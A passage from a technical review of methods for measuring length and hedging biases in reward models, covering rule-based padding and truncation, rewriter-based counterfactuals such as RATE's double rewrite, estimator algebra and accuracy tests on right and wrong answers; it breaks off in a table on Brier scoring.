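Leng and colleagues then trained reward models further on edited pairs of this kind, so that a high rating would raise the score of a chosen response and lower that of a rejected one. They trained the language model Llama3-8B once with the original reward model and once with the adjusted one, using the same prompts, some of which asked for a rating. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. When the language model gave direct answers,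 the error was 0.02 to 0.15 lower with the adjusted reward model on all six test sets. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it fell from 0.22 to 0.12 while accuracy stayed at about 77 per cent. Since the prompts were the same, this is good evidence that the reward model's preference for high ratings contributed to the overconfidence.

### Weaker and stronger hedges

Hedging can have a dose-response curve just as length can, but the experimenter first needs a way to put hedges in order of strength.

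Counting words from a list is the easiest way to measure hedging. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) count confidence markers such as "clearly" and "definitely", subtract the number of uncertainty markers such as "seems" and "perhaps", and report the result per 100 words. One "perhaps" scores −10 in a ten-word answer and −0.5 in a 200-word answer. The count helps find hedges that were already in the original response, but it treats every marker as equally strong and misses any phrase that is not on the list.

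Another option is to use phrases that people have rated. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 participants a trivia question and the opening of an AI system's reply, without the answer, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. The share who would rely on it measures how confident the opening sounds. Some near-synonyms got very different results, with 24 per cent of participants relying on the reply after "It is probable it's" and 68 per cent after "It is likely it's". With 25 participants, the standard error can be as large as 10 percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little.

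The phrases that inspired the least confidence were often long, and many contained two hedges, as in "I'm not entirely certain, maybe it's". An experimenter who simply worked down the list would therefore be changing length along with strength. But the ratings also contain openings of equal length that cover most of the range:

| Three-word opening | Participants who relied on the reply |
|---|---|
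| I'm guessing it's | 8% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I know it's | 100% |

If a reward model's score rose steadily from the top to the bottom of this series, word count could not be the reason.

In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) had the language model Gemini Ultra score the text itself instead of looking phrases up. It estimated each claim's decisiveness, which they define as the probability a reader would assign to the claim being true, judging only from the response. To check these estimates, they added hedges to 100 answers and compared Gemini's average score for each phrase with the probabilities people gave that phrase in a survey. The two generally agreed.

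Readers can disagree about how strong a hedge is, and an average hides this. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, therefore describe each phrase by a distribution of perceived confidence. They collected hedges from three language models and had another model work each one into statements that nobody could verify. Several language models then rated how confident each statement sounded, and Yeh and colleagues fitted a beta distribution to the ratings. A beta distribution has a mean, μ, and a concentration, κ, which is higher when the ratings agree. Its standard deviation is

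$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

A phrase with a mean of 0.6 has a standard deviation of about 0.15 if its concentration is 10 and about 0.35 if its concentration is 1. The phrase with the higher concentration suits a graded series better, because readers would place it at roughly the same point. Since the raters were language models, an experimenter who cares about human readers should check a sample of the phrases with people. Yeh and colleagues also stress that cues interact with each other and with the context. For example, "I think" may lose its rated strength before a sentence containing "definitely".

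### Where the hedge sits and how much it covers

The same hedge can apply to one claim or to a whole answer. Yona and colleagues describe an answer that plainly calls Barack Obama an American politician and then hedges his birth year with "I think" and "I'm not sure". Only the year is in doubt, so they score the decisiveness of each claim separately.

Averaging the decisiveness scores of an answer's claims gives a simple measure of how much of the answer is hedged. Suppose an answer makes five claims, each with a decisiveness of 1, and a hedge lowers a claim's decisiveness to 0.5. Hedging one claim lowers the average to 0.9, and hedging all five lowers it to 0.5. A study that puts one hedge at the start of every response will therefore apply a strong treatment to one-sentence answers and a weak or ambiguous one to long answers, where readers may not know which claims the hedge applies to.

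A rule can separately vary where a hedge appears and how many claims it covers. One version could put "I think" before the first claim and another could put it before the last. Because both versions would contain the same words, a difference in score would have to come from the hedge's position, including which claim it qualifies. A third version with "I think" before every claim would show the effect of coverage, though it would also be longer and more repetitive. Leng and colleagues avoided ambiguity about coverage because their instruction defined the rating as applying to the whole response.

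### Padding by rule

Testing by rule whether a reward model scores longer answers higher is easiest when the added text has a fixed source and a fixed amount. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* adds padding in proportion to the length of the original response. A ratio of 50 per cent adds five words to a ten-word answer and 100 words to a 200-word answer. Adding a fixed 50 words would instead lengthen the short answer by 500 per cent and the long one by 25 per cent. Either method is acceptable, but they can give different average score shifts for the same reward model.

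The paper reports the mean absolute change in its own dialogue measure, a figure that doesn't show whether scores rose or fell. If padding raised half of the scores by 0.2 and lowered the other half by 0.2, the mean absolute change would be 0.2 and the mean shift would be zero. Testing for length bias requires the direction of the change, so anyone who uses this method on a reward model should also report the mean shift.

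Added text can also break an instruction in the prompt. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, the instruction is to give the first ten Fibonacci numbers. A reward model specially trained to give meaningful scores partway through a response lowered its score when the response continued to an eleventh number. That would be a reasonable penalty for ignoring the instruction, so it would not show that the model penalizes length itself.

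### Truncation by rule

Most experiments that cut text mechanically had aims other than measuring length bias. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) describes reward models trained on shortened responses from UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset. The cuts left between 50 and 10 per cent of each response. Models trained on 50 or 40 per cent of each response picked the preferred response about as accurately as models trained on full responses, and more accurately in some tasks. Accuracy fell slightly when 30 per cent or less remained.

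Much of what distinguishes a preferred response thus seems to appear early. Length may still matter, because a proportional cut leaves the longer response longer. For example, cutting responses of 400 and 200 words to 40 per cent leaves 160 and 80 words. A reward model that simply scored the longer response higher would rank the two the same way before and after the cut. Cutting both responses to 80 words would remove that cue.

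*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* compares reward models' outputs halfway through each response with their outputs at the end. Seven ordinary reward models picked the preferred response in 84 to 94 per cent of pairs at the end, but in only 48 to 60 per cent at the halfway point, where guessing would give 50. Training designed to make the intermediate outputs meaningful raised the halfway figure to as much as 88.9 per cent. The first half evidently contained enough information, but the ordinary models had learned to produce a useful score only at the final token, which is usually an end-of-response marker.

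In a truncation test, the experimenter should put the end marker back after the cut. Otherwise, the missing marker, rather than the missing text, may cause the change in score. Even with the marker in place, a cut in the middle of a sentence may affect the score from a reward model trained on complete responses, which is a reason to cut at sentence boundaries.

The effect also depends on which part of the response the rule removes. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tests reward models on worked solutions to reasoning problems. The experimenters separately removed the question, the early steps, the later steps, or everything except the final answer, and measured the absolute change in score. Removing the question generally changed the score less than removing parts of the solution. Two 50-word cuts could therefore change the score by very different amounts if one removed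 a restatement of the problem and the other removed a step in the argument. Because the changes are absolute, we can't tell from them whether the shorter versions scored higher or lower.

None of these truncation results isolates the effect of length, because the cuts remove content along with words. A rule that deletes only exact repetitions would isolate it better, but it works only on responses that contain them.

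### The same edits with a language model as judge

Some researchers have made similar edits to text and had a language model judge the results. Their findings may not hold for reward models, because such a judge follows written instructions and gives its verdict in words, while a reward model is trained on preference data to output a score.

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) uses the 20 most common strengtheners and the 20 most common hedges from the lists by Zhou and colleagues. The phrases are fixed, but GPT-4o worked them into the answers and people corrected the results, so the edit is only partly rule-based. The judges saw a question, a reference answer and the edited answer, and decided whether the edited answer was correct. The following figures are for 844 answers that people had marked as correct:

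| Judge | Plain answers accepted | With a strengthener | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |

The order is the same as in the OpenAssistant scores, with plain answers first and hedged answers last. But for the smaller judge, the strengthener accounts for only about a tenth of the loss from hedging, compared with more than half for the OpenAssistant model, so most of the smaller judge's penalty seems to be for the caution. The larger judge lost only three percentage points.

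Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had a language model edit 2,939 moral dilemmas from Reddit by removing one sentence, inserting one irrelevant sentence or changing a trivial detail, with strict limits on how much it could alter. Across four judges, these edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts. But the same judges also changed their verdicts on 4 to 13 per cent of the unedited dilemmas when given them again, so random variation may account for much of the 7.5 per cent. A reward model, by contrast, normally gives the same text the same score every time, so an experimenter can attribute even a small shift to the edit, though not necessarily to the feature that the edit was meant to change.

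## Edits written by a language model, and rewriting twice

Researchers who want edits fitted to each response ask a language model to make the response longer, shorter or more cautious. A fixed rule can add the same hedge to every answer, but it can't put "perhaps" in the one sentence that needs it, or shorten an explanation without risking a gap in the argument. The model's version usually reads naturally, but it can also include unrequested changes, such as corrected typos, that affect the score.

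Reber and colleagues propose RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), which rewrites each response twice, once to change the feature and once to change it back, and compares the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. The method works when rewriting introduces similar unwanted changes in both directions. This is probably not true of length, because lengthening a response tends to add facts and shortening it tends to drop them.

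### Instructions for the rewriter

A typical instruction from Reber and colleagues is "Rewrite this response to express negative sentiment and change *nothing* else." The wording determines which feature the experiment tests, because a different request would produce different rewrites. For example, Reber and colleagues contrast a plain request for a more helpful response with one that makes "helpful" more precise by also asking for additional relevant information or clarification.

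A rewriter changing an answer's length can't strictly follow "change nothing else", because any added words also add content, and a loose instruction leaves that content up to the rewriter's habits. In *VoirDire*, a study of language models as judges, Shin and Sala (2026) use a tighter instruction for shortening. Their rewriter has to remove redundancy while keeping the claims, sentiment and numbers, and they discard any pair that fails automatic checks. Answers that can't be shortened without losing content are more likely to fail, so the result applies mainly to answers with redundant wording.

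Another approach is to restrict where the rewriter may edit. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a language model quote the passages that show the behavior under study. The rewriter then edits only those passages, unless the answer would stop making sense without changes elsewhere. This suits hedging better than length, because hedges are identifiable phrases while length is a property of the whole text.

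The choice of rewriter matters as well as the instruction. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) compares verbose and terse versions of the reasoning that language models write before answering. The versions were written either by the model under test or by a shared model, Qwen3-32B. The sign of the verbosity effect differed between the two sources in 18 of 52 comparisons. The shared model's verbose versions were typically 17 to 45 per cent longer, so the rewriters differed in how much they added as well as in style. The outcome was not a reward score, but the result of a reward-model test that uses a single rewriter could also depend on which rewriter was chosen.

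Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the edits and adjusted their instructions after reading the output. When a response was phrased as a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, so they added an instruction not to. GPT-4o also didn't see the user's prompt. They think this may not matter for length, but a rewriter can't reliably identify which details an answer needs without seeing the question. The method is cheap, at about $60 for two rewrites of each of 25,000 film reviews.

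### Earlier work on counterfactual text

Researchers were testing models on deliberately altered text before language models could write the edits. In *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change the opinion of one aspect, such as the ambiance. They measured how much each edit changed a neural network's prediction of the overall sentiment. Human editors are expensive, which limits how many features and datasets a study can cover.

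Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, prompted a language model to change one concept in a text and leave confounding concepts alone. Because repeating this for every explanation takes a lot of computation, they also developed a matching method, which searches existing texts for one that resembles the counterfactual, using a numerical representation trained with a language model's help. Matching avoids the side effects of rewriting because it leaves the matched text unedited, but close matches are rare when the concept is length.

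Researchers still commonly use a single rewrite in place of the ideal counterfactual. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on such rewrites and describes them as approximations, because ideal textual counterfactuals are intractable. *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs* (2024) uses a language model to make text sound angrier, and warns that biases in the generated text can keep the rewrite from isolating anger. Reber and colleagues introduced a correction for this kind of error.

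### Three ways to estimate the effect

Let w be 1 if a response has the target feature and 0 if it doesn't. For length, the experimenter can set a cutoff, such as a number of characters. Let Re(y, w) be the text that the rewriter returns when instructed to give response y the feature value w.

The naive estimator is the simple difference in averages described earlier, here between n₁ responses with the feature and n₀ without it:

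$$\hat\tau_{\text{naive}} = \frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i:\,w_i=1} R(x_i,y_i) - \frac{1}{n_0}\sum_{i:\,w_i=0} R(x_i,y_i)$$

The other two estimators compare versions of the same response. For length, the comparisons are as follows:

| Estimator | If the original is short | If the original is long |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | Lengthened version minus original | Original minus shortened version |
| Double rewrite | Lengthened version minus the lengthened version shortened again | Shortened version lengthened again minus shortened version |

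The full procedure has four steps:

1. Label each response as having the feature or not.
2. Rewrite each response to the opposite value, then rewrite the result back to the original value.
3. Score both rewrites under the original prompt, and subtract the score of the version without the feature from the score of the version with it.
4. Average these differences over the responses that had the feature to begin with, which gives the ATT, and over the others, which gives the ATU. Weight the two averages by group size to get the average treatment effect.

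The double-rewrite estimate compares the two rewrites and doesn't use the original response's score. An example from Reber and colleagues shows why this helps. An original with typos scores −7.6. The first rewrite changes the target feature and corrects the typos, scoring −5.6. The second changes the feature back but leaves the typos corrected, and also scores −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 2 points, all of it from the corrected typos, while comparing the two rewrites gives zero.

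### Why the errors cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the right answer under two assumptions. They divide a response into the target feature (W), features that rewriting never alters, such as the topic (Z), and features that it may alter, such as spelling and formatting (ξ).

They assume that a rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from a distribution that doesn't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The rewriter may fix typos every time or only sometimes, as long as it is no likelier to fix them when lengthening than when shortening. They also assume that the score is a sum,

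$$R = g(W, Z) + h(\xi)$$

so that fixing a typo is worth the same number of points in a long answer as in a short one. (Both parts can also depend on the prompt, which stays the same throughout.)

Take a response without the feature. The first rewrite has the feature and a fresh draw ξ′, and the second lacks the feature and has another draw ξ″. The expected difference between their scores is

$$g(1,Z) + \mathbb{E}[h(\xi')] - g(0,Z) - \mathbb{E}[h(\xi'')] = g(1,Z) - g(0,Z)$$

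because ξ′ and ξ″ come from the same distribution. In a perfect pair of counterfactuals, both versions would keep the original ξ, so h(ξ) would cancel and the difference would again be g(1, Z) − g(0, Z). The double rewrite therefore has the correct expected value for each response. The same argument works for a response that starts with the feature. Averaging gives unbiased estimates of the ATU, the ATT and the average treatment effect, and if the scores are bounded and the responses are a random sample, the estimates approach the true values as the sample grows.

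In the same notation, let μ be the average of h(ξ) after a rewrite, and let h₁ and h₀ be its averages in the originals with and without the feature. A single rewrite biases the estimated effect by μ − h₀ when it adds the feature and by h₁ − μ when it removes it. If half of the originals have the feature, the overall bias is (h₁ − h₀)/2. The improvement from rewriting cancels, but half of the difference in spelling, formatting and so on between the two groups of originals remains. If long answers in the dataset are tidier than short ones, the estimated effect of length will include half of the value of that extra tidiness.

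If the score is not a sum, the double rewrite can still measure something useful. Suppose a reward model rewards length only in well-formatted text. Both rewrites are well formatted, so the estimate gives the effect of length in text like the rewriter's, which can differ from the effect in the messy originals. This may be the more relevant figure for a developer whose reward model will mostly score the output of a similar language model. Reber and colleagues present their assumptions only as sufficient conditions, to show that imperfect rewrites can in principle yield a causal estimate.

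### Tests where the answer should be zero

To test whether RATE recovers a known effect, one feature Reber and colleagues used was whether a film review begins with a vowel, which shouldn't affect the score. They used data in which reviews beginning with a vowel were more likely to have scrambled spelling, so a method misled by typos would find a large effect of vowels.

One review opens "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and scores 0.064. The first rewrite opens with "Picture", corrects the spelling and scores 0.096. The second restores "Imagine", keeps the correct spelling and scores 0.095. The paper prints a random sample of ten such reviews, three of which originally began with a vowel. For those three, the average estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −0.021 with the single rewrite and 0.0001 with the double rewrite. In the full experiments, the naive and single-rewrite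 estimates were highly sensitive to associations of this kind in the data, unlike the double-rewrite estimates.

Reber and colleagues also applied the double rewrite in the sentiment-classifier test described earlier. The double-rewrite estimate of the length effect stayed near zero while the naive estimate rose. They ran a similar test with ArmoRM, a public reward model, on HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated for qualities such as helpfulness, and varied how strongly helpfulness correlated with complexity. The true effect is unknown here, but the double-rewrite estimate remained stable while the naive estimate shifted.

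These are good tests of whether the method resists correlations in the data, but much weaker tests of whether its errors are the same in both directions. Changing the first word of a review requires no new facts in either direction. Lengthening a review may well add details about the film, but a sentiment classifier will mostly ignore them, whereas a reward model is supposed to reward useful information. The stability of the double-rewrite estimate doesn't show that the errors are the same either, because a constant error would not change when the experimenter resampled the data.

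### Length estimates for public reward models

Reber and colleagues also estimated the effect of length on ArmoRM's scores for answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit. One and two rewrites gave drastically different results. The paper prints the scores of eight randomly chosen answers, enough to compare all the estimators on a small scale:

| Originals | Mean score, original | Mean score, first rewrite | Mean score, second rewrite | Single-rewrite effect | Double-rewrite effect |
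|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four short answers | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.134 | +0.029 | +0.004 |
| Four long answers | 0.123 | 0.114 | 0.114 | +0.009 | 0.000 |

The naive estimate for these eight answers is 0.123 − 0.109, or +0.014. The single rewrite gives +0.019 on average and the double rewrite +0.002, with a standard error of about 0.003. Eight answers are too few to establish ArmoRM's true response to length, but they show where the single-rewrite effect comes from. The short answers gained 0.029 when the rewriter lengthened them and lost only 0.004 of that when it shortened them again, so most of the gain came from something other than the added length, probably cleaner prose.

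A ninth answer, which the paper prints in full, explains why people shake their limbs after stretching. The original has about 70 words and includes a garbled clause about "opposing muscles to contract". The lengthened version has about 117 words, repairs the clause and mostly spells out the same explanation. The second rewrite has about 56 words. The original scores 0.113, the lengthened version 0.127 and the second rewrite 0.138. Comparing the lengthened version with the original therefore suggests that length raises the score, while comparing it with the second rewrite suggests that length lowers it.

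The second rewrite did not restore the original length. The texts differ by about 46 words in the single-rewrite comparison and about 61 words in the double-rewrite comparison. The procedure allows this because it records only whether a text counts as long or short. Anyone using RATE for length should report the word counts of both rewrites and the effect per word as well as the total effect.

Reber and colleagues then compared three reward models: FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, which earlier work had described as biased towards length; OffsetBias, which NCSOFT designed to correct several of FsfairX's suspected biases; and ArmoRM. For FsfairX, the naive estimate of the length effect was larger than the double-rewrite estimate. Reber and colleagues suggest that evaluations may have overstated this model's length bias because long answers in the test data were better in other ways.

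That is plausible, and the algebra of omitted variables predicts it. But the two estimates can also differ because the gap in length between long and short answers is not the same in both. Suppose a reward model adds 0.002 points per word and responds to nothing else. If the long and short answers in a dataset differ by 150 words on average, the naive estimate is 0.30. If the rewriter's long and short versions differ by only 60 words, the double-rewrite estimate is 0.12. The naive estimate would then look inflated, although both are correct for the lengths they compare. Matching the word gaps, or dividing by them, would show how much of the difference comes from confounding. The finding also covers only one reward model, so it doesn't justify dismissing length bias in general.

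The comparison between FsfairX and NCSOFT's model is more reliable because both can score the same rewritten texts. The double-rewrite estimate of the length effect was close to zero for NCSOFT's model, which Reber and colleagues take as evidence that NCSOFT had removed the remaining bias. The model did respond less to whatever the lengthening changed, but it may reward extra words less or reward the information that came with them less, and the second would not be an improvement. NCSOFT's model also penalized complex wording more than FsfairX did. If lengthened answers use more elaborate phrasing, this penalty could offset some remaining preference for length. ArmoRM showed little length bias without penalizing complexity.

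### When lengthening and shortening cause different changes

The double rewrite cancels errors that are the same in both directions. To see what is left when they differ, let μ_L be the average contribution of off-target changes to the score of a lengthened text, and μ_S the same for a shortened text. In every pair, the last step that produced the long version was a lengthening and the last step that produced the short version was a shortening. The expected difference is therefore

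$$g(1,Z) - g(0,Z) + (\mu_L - \mu_S)$$

The remaining bias, μ_L − μ_S, is the same whether the original was long or short, so it affects the ATT and the ATU equally and does not average out.

Suppose any rewrite gains 2 points by fixing typos. Lengthened versions also contain new facts worth 0.5 points, and shortened versions lack facts worth 0.3. Then μ_L is 2.5, μ_S is 1.7 and the bias is 0.8. If the true effect of the extra words is 0.1, the double rewrite gives 0.9, because it removes the 2 points for typos but not the 0.8 for facts.

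The double rewrite can do worse than a single one when the originals are clean. If there are no typos to fix in this example, a single rewrite gives 0.6 for short originals (0.1 for the words and 0.5 for the new facts) and 0.4 for long ones (0.1 and 0.3), while the double rewrite still gives 0.9 for both. Many tests use responses written by a language model, which have few typos, so the second rewrite has less to cancel. Bharadwaj and colleagues, for example, used double rewriting on GPT-4o responses to compare reward models with people.

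Real rewriting departs from the formula because the second rewrite starts from the first. Shortening a lengthened answer may remove exactly the facts that the lengthening added. A rewriter lengthening a shortened answer can't restore lost facts it doesn't know, so it has to add filler or new material. One long ELI5 answer, about why its writer left the website Digg, scores 0.137. The shortened version scores 0.113, and the version that GPT-4o lengthened again scores 0.110. The last version includes the remark that moving between platforms "was quite a journey". The two rewrites of this answer are a short text and the same text plus some filler, so comparing them is, unintentionally, closer to a test of length alone than most of the other pairs.

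The problem is clearest in the paper's examples for helpfulness. A response that summarizes treatments for anxiety scores 0.164. GPT-4o makes it unhelpful by reducing it to "There are pills and talking", which scores 0.047. When asked to make that helpful again, GPT-4o instead asks for more details, and this second rewrite scores 0.040. For this response, the estimated effect of helpfulness is +0.117 with a single rewrite (the original's score minus the first rewrite's) and −0.007 with a double rewrite (the second rewrite's score minus the first's). The proof assumes that the second rewrite is helpful, but in this example it isn't.

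Collecting more data would not reduce the bias. Shin and Sala prove a related result for paired scores used to estimate how a panel of judges reacts to superficial edits. Their bound on the error has one term for sampling and another for flaws in the edits and noise in the judges, both divided by the strength of the reaction. By the same logic, a flaw that shifts the score by 0.05 points hardly matters if length shifts it by 1 point, but can determine the sign of the estimated effect if length shifts it by only 0.03. Small true effects are likely in well-built reward models.

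An experimenter can try to measure μ_L − μ_S by counting the claims in both versions and using separate control edits to estimate how much each claim changes the score. This gives up part of RATE's appeal, which is that the experimenter doesn't have to list the other things that affect the score. Lin and colleagues recommend checking how sensitive such an estimate is to anything missing from the list. A simpler precaution is to tell the rewriter to lengthen only by restating what is already there, then check a sample for new facts. If the instruction asks for extra information, the added facts are part of the treatment, so they don't bias the result, which is the effect of elaboration.

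He and colleagues provide indirect evidence that adding a behavior to a response and removing it do not have equal and opposite effects on the score. They had language models describe behaviors that seemed to explain why a reward model preferred one response to another. They then added each behavior to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. For the reward model FsfairX, with one of their best-performing explainers, adding the behavior raised the score in 65 per cent of cases and removing it lowered the score in 59 per cent. Both happened in only 48 per cent. This pattern would appear if rewriting generally raised scores, because that would add to the effect of additions and offset the effect of removals. The gap could also come from differences between the responses, since the additions and removals were made to different ones.

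### Does the same problem affect hedging?

Adding or removing a hedge usually changes fewer words and facts than lengthening or shortening a response, so the leftover bias should be smaller. If hedged versions are ten words longer and the reward model adds 0.002 points per word, length contributes only 0.02 points to the score difference. But the changes still differ depending on whether the hedge is added or removed, and some affect meaning.

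A rewriter that adds caution may make something up. In an example from He and colleagues, the original answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The more cautious version adds "roughly 80–90% confidence" that performance will stay close to that estimate, a figure with no basis in the user's question. Because the caveat adds a claim, the cautious version contains more information than the plain one, or at least appears to. By contrast, their edit for assertiveness only replaces "can" with "should".

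Removing hedges can also turn a true statement into a false one. "The drug may reduce the risk" might be right where "the drug reduces the risk" is wrong. If the reward model penalizes the error, the score shift includes that penalty. Whether the penalty counts as part of the effect of hedging depends on the purpose of the test. Testers can separate the penalty from the rest of the effect by using answers known to be right or wrong.

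Once the first rewrite has removed the hedges, the text no longer shows the second rewrite which claims were in doubt. For example, the answer about Barack Obama states his profession plainly and hedges his birth year. The first rewrite makes both claims plain, and the second may hedge both or only the profession. The hedged version in the double-rewrite pair then has more hedging, or worse-placed hedging, than anything in the original data. Specifying which claim to hedge in the rewrite instruction could limit this.

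Reber and colleagues did not test hedging. Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the double rewrite to vagueness, but their vague answers replace a few specific claims with many broad ones, which changes the content by design. Their result therefore doesn't show how phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" affect reward-model scores.

### Alternatives to rewriting back

An experimenter can also rewrite the original once in each direction and compare the two results, instead of rewriting a rewrite. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) does this with research manuscripts and language models that act as peer reviewers. One model rewrites each manuscript into a positive and a negative variant on the same rhetorical dimension, and the paper compares the variants' scores with each other and with the original's. Both variants have been rewritten once, so the general effect of rewriting cancels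 in the comparison between them.

For length, this means asking for a longer and a shorter version of the same answer. Both versions are one step from the original, so the long version isn't rebuilt from a text that has already lost facts. The bias μ_L − μ_S remains, and it may be larger than in a double rewrite that ends in filler, because the long version keeps all the original facts while the short one may not. The two versions also differ more in length than either does from the original. Comparing both with the original's score provides a useful check. If the longer version scores 0.3 above the original and the shorter version 0.3 below, the reward model may be responding to length or content in both directions. If both score 0.3 above it, the rewriter's polish is the more likely explanation.

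Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, instead vary text by turning a feature inside the language model up or down while it writes. They find the feature with sparse autoencoders, which break the model's internal activity into separate features. They show that a naive comparison of the resulting texts is still substantially biased, because the same words convey both the treatment and everything else about the text. To correct for this, they use residualization, which generally means subtracting from one variable the part that another variable predicts. For length, the correction would have to separate the number of words from the number of facts, which is possible only if some of the generated texts are long without being more informative.

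## Edits to answers known to be right or wrong

A score shift shows that a reward model responds to length or hedging, but not whether that response is a mistake. If padding a travel guide lowers its score by 0.3, the reward model may penalize length too heavily, or the padding may have made the guide worse. Mistakes are easier to identify with arithmetic problems and factual questions, because the experimenter can check which answers are right. A correct solution should score higher than a wrong one regardless of length, so if lengthening the correct solution pushes its score below the wrong one's, the reward model has made an error, even if the longer version is tedious to read.

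### Long and short solutions to arithmetic problems

Fein and colleagues ran this test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They had a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt each problem 100 times, checked the answers, and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. They then asked the same model to make the correct solution at least two to three times longer, with more explanation and context but the same answer. The correct solutions averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184, and the lengthened correct ones 477.

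Each reward model compared the incorrect solution with the concise correct one, then with the verbose correct one. Its accuracy in each comparison is the share of problems in which the correct solution scored higher. If length doesn't affect which solution scores higher, accuracy should be the same in both comparisons.

Accuracy is easier to interpret than a raw score shift, because a reward model might reasonably deduct something for using 477 words on a problem that needs 171. Suppose the concise correct solution scores 3.0 and the incorrect one scores 1.0. If the verbose correct solution scores 2.5, it still ranks above the incorrect one, and the deduction may be fair. If it scores 0.8, it ranks below the incorrect one. Accuracy falls only in the second case, and it doesn't depend on the reward model's scale.

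When the problems are easy, length can affect scores with little change in accuracy. If the score gaps between right and wrong answers follow a normal distribution, a length penalty of half a standard deviation cuts accuracy from 84 to 69 per cent on harder problems, but only from 99 to 97 per cent on easy ones. Fein and colleagues therefore chose question sets that current reward models handle fairly well but not perfectly.

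The tests covered an older DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant, three Skywork-Reward-V2 models and one model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI). The Skywork models share a training procedure but start from different language models.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
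| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa mostly picked the longer solution, which was always the correct one in this comparison. When the solutions had similar lengths, it did no better than guessing, so its 83.7 per cent accuracy isn't evidence of skill at arithmetic. Picking the longer solution would presumably have pushed its accuracy far below 50 per cent if the wrong solutions had been the long ones, but the experiment included no verbose wrong solutions.

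The four newer models lost accuracy when the correct solution was long. AllenAI's model scored the wrong solution higher in 19 per cent of problems when the correct one was concise and in 44 per cent when it was verbose. Fein and colleagues call this overcorrection. Developers curated these models' training data to remove the preference for long responses, and may have created a preference for short ones.

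That explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't compare the same model trained with and without the curated data. The newer models also differ from DeBERTa in other ways, and may be better at detecting repetitive rewrites. They also don't give low scores to long text in general. On RewardBench 2, a later version of RewardBench with more varied prompts, the rank correlation between length and score was 0.27 to 0.47 for the four newer models, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. These correlations are calculated across different responses, so better content in the longer ones could account for them.

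Mistakes in the verbose solutions could also have lowered accuracy. Fein and colleagues checked the original solutions but describe no check of the rewritten ones. A small model can introduce a false step or even change the answer when it adds explanation, and a reward model should score such a solution lower. Still, mistakes are unlikely to explain the largest drop, AllenAI's 25 points, because at least a quarter of the rewrites would have to contain errors even if the reward model detected every one. For Skywork-Llama-8B, errors in 7.5 per cent of the rewrites could be enough. Rechecking the final answers would be easy, though it wouldn't catch every false step.

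### Hedged and plain answers

For hedging, Fein and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of GSM8K and three other question sets: MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects; BigBench, a collection of varied tasks; and PlausibleQA, which pairs factual questions with believable wrong answers. They put each answer after either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". With C for a correct answer, I for an incorrect one and U for the hedge, they argue that a reward model capable of the task should score the four versions in this order:

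$$r(C) \ge r(C+U) \ge r(I+U) \ge r(I)$$

Correct answers come first, and the hedge costs points when the answer is right and earns them when it is wrong.

All five reward models departed from this order. When the correct answer was hedged and the incorrect one wasn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for DeBERTa, 22.6 for AllenAI's model and between 23.1 and 30.6 for the Skywork models. In 15 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the hedged correct answer outscored the plain incorrect one less than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer higher on only 26.5 per cent of the GSM8K questions.

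The models did even worse with two copies of the same wrong answer, where the hedged copy should score higher. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged copy higher on 0.7 per cent of GSM8K questions and 2.4 per cent of MMLU questions. The hedged copy scored higher more than half the time in only one of the 20 combinations, AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, where the figure was 62.6 per cent.

The hedged opening is seven words longer than the plain one. This probably matters little for the newer models, because they lost between 7.5 and 25 points from about 300 extra words in the arithmetic test. A more serious concern is that part of the penalty could be for putting any comment before the answer, as in the earlier OpenAssistant test by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues.

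### When a hedge should cost points

The Brier score, a standard method of grading forecasts, gives the same order. Let c be the confidence that the wording conveys, from 0 to 1. A right answer scores −(1 − c)² and a wrong one scores −c², so the best possible score is zero. Suppose a plain answer conveys a confidence of 1 and the hedged one 0.6.

| Wording | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
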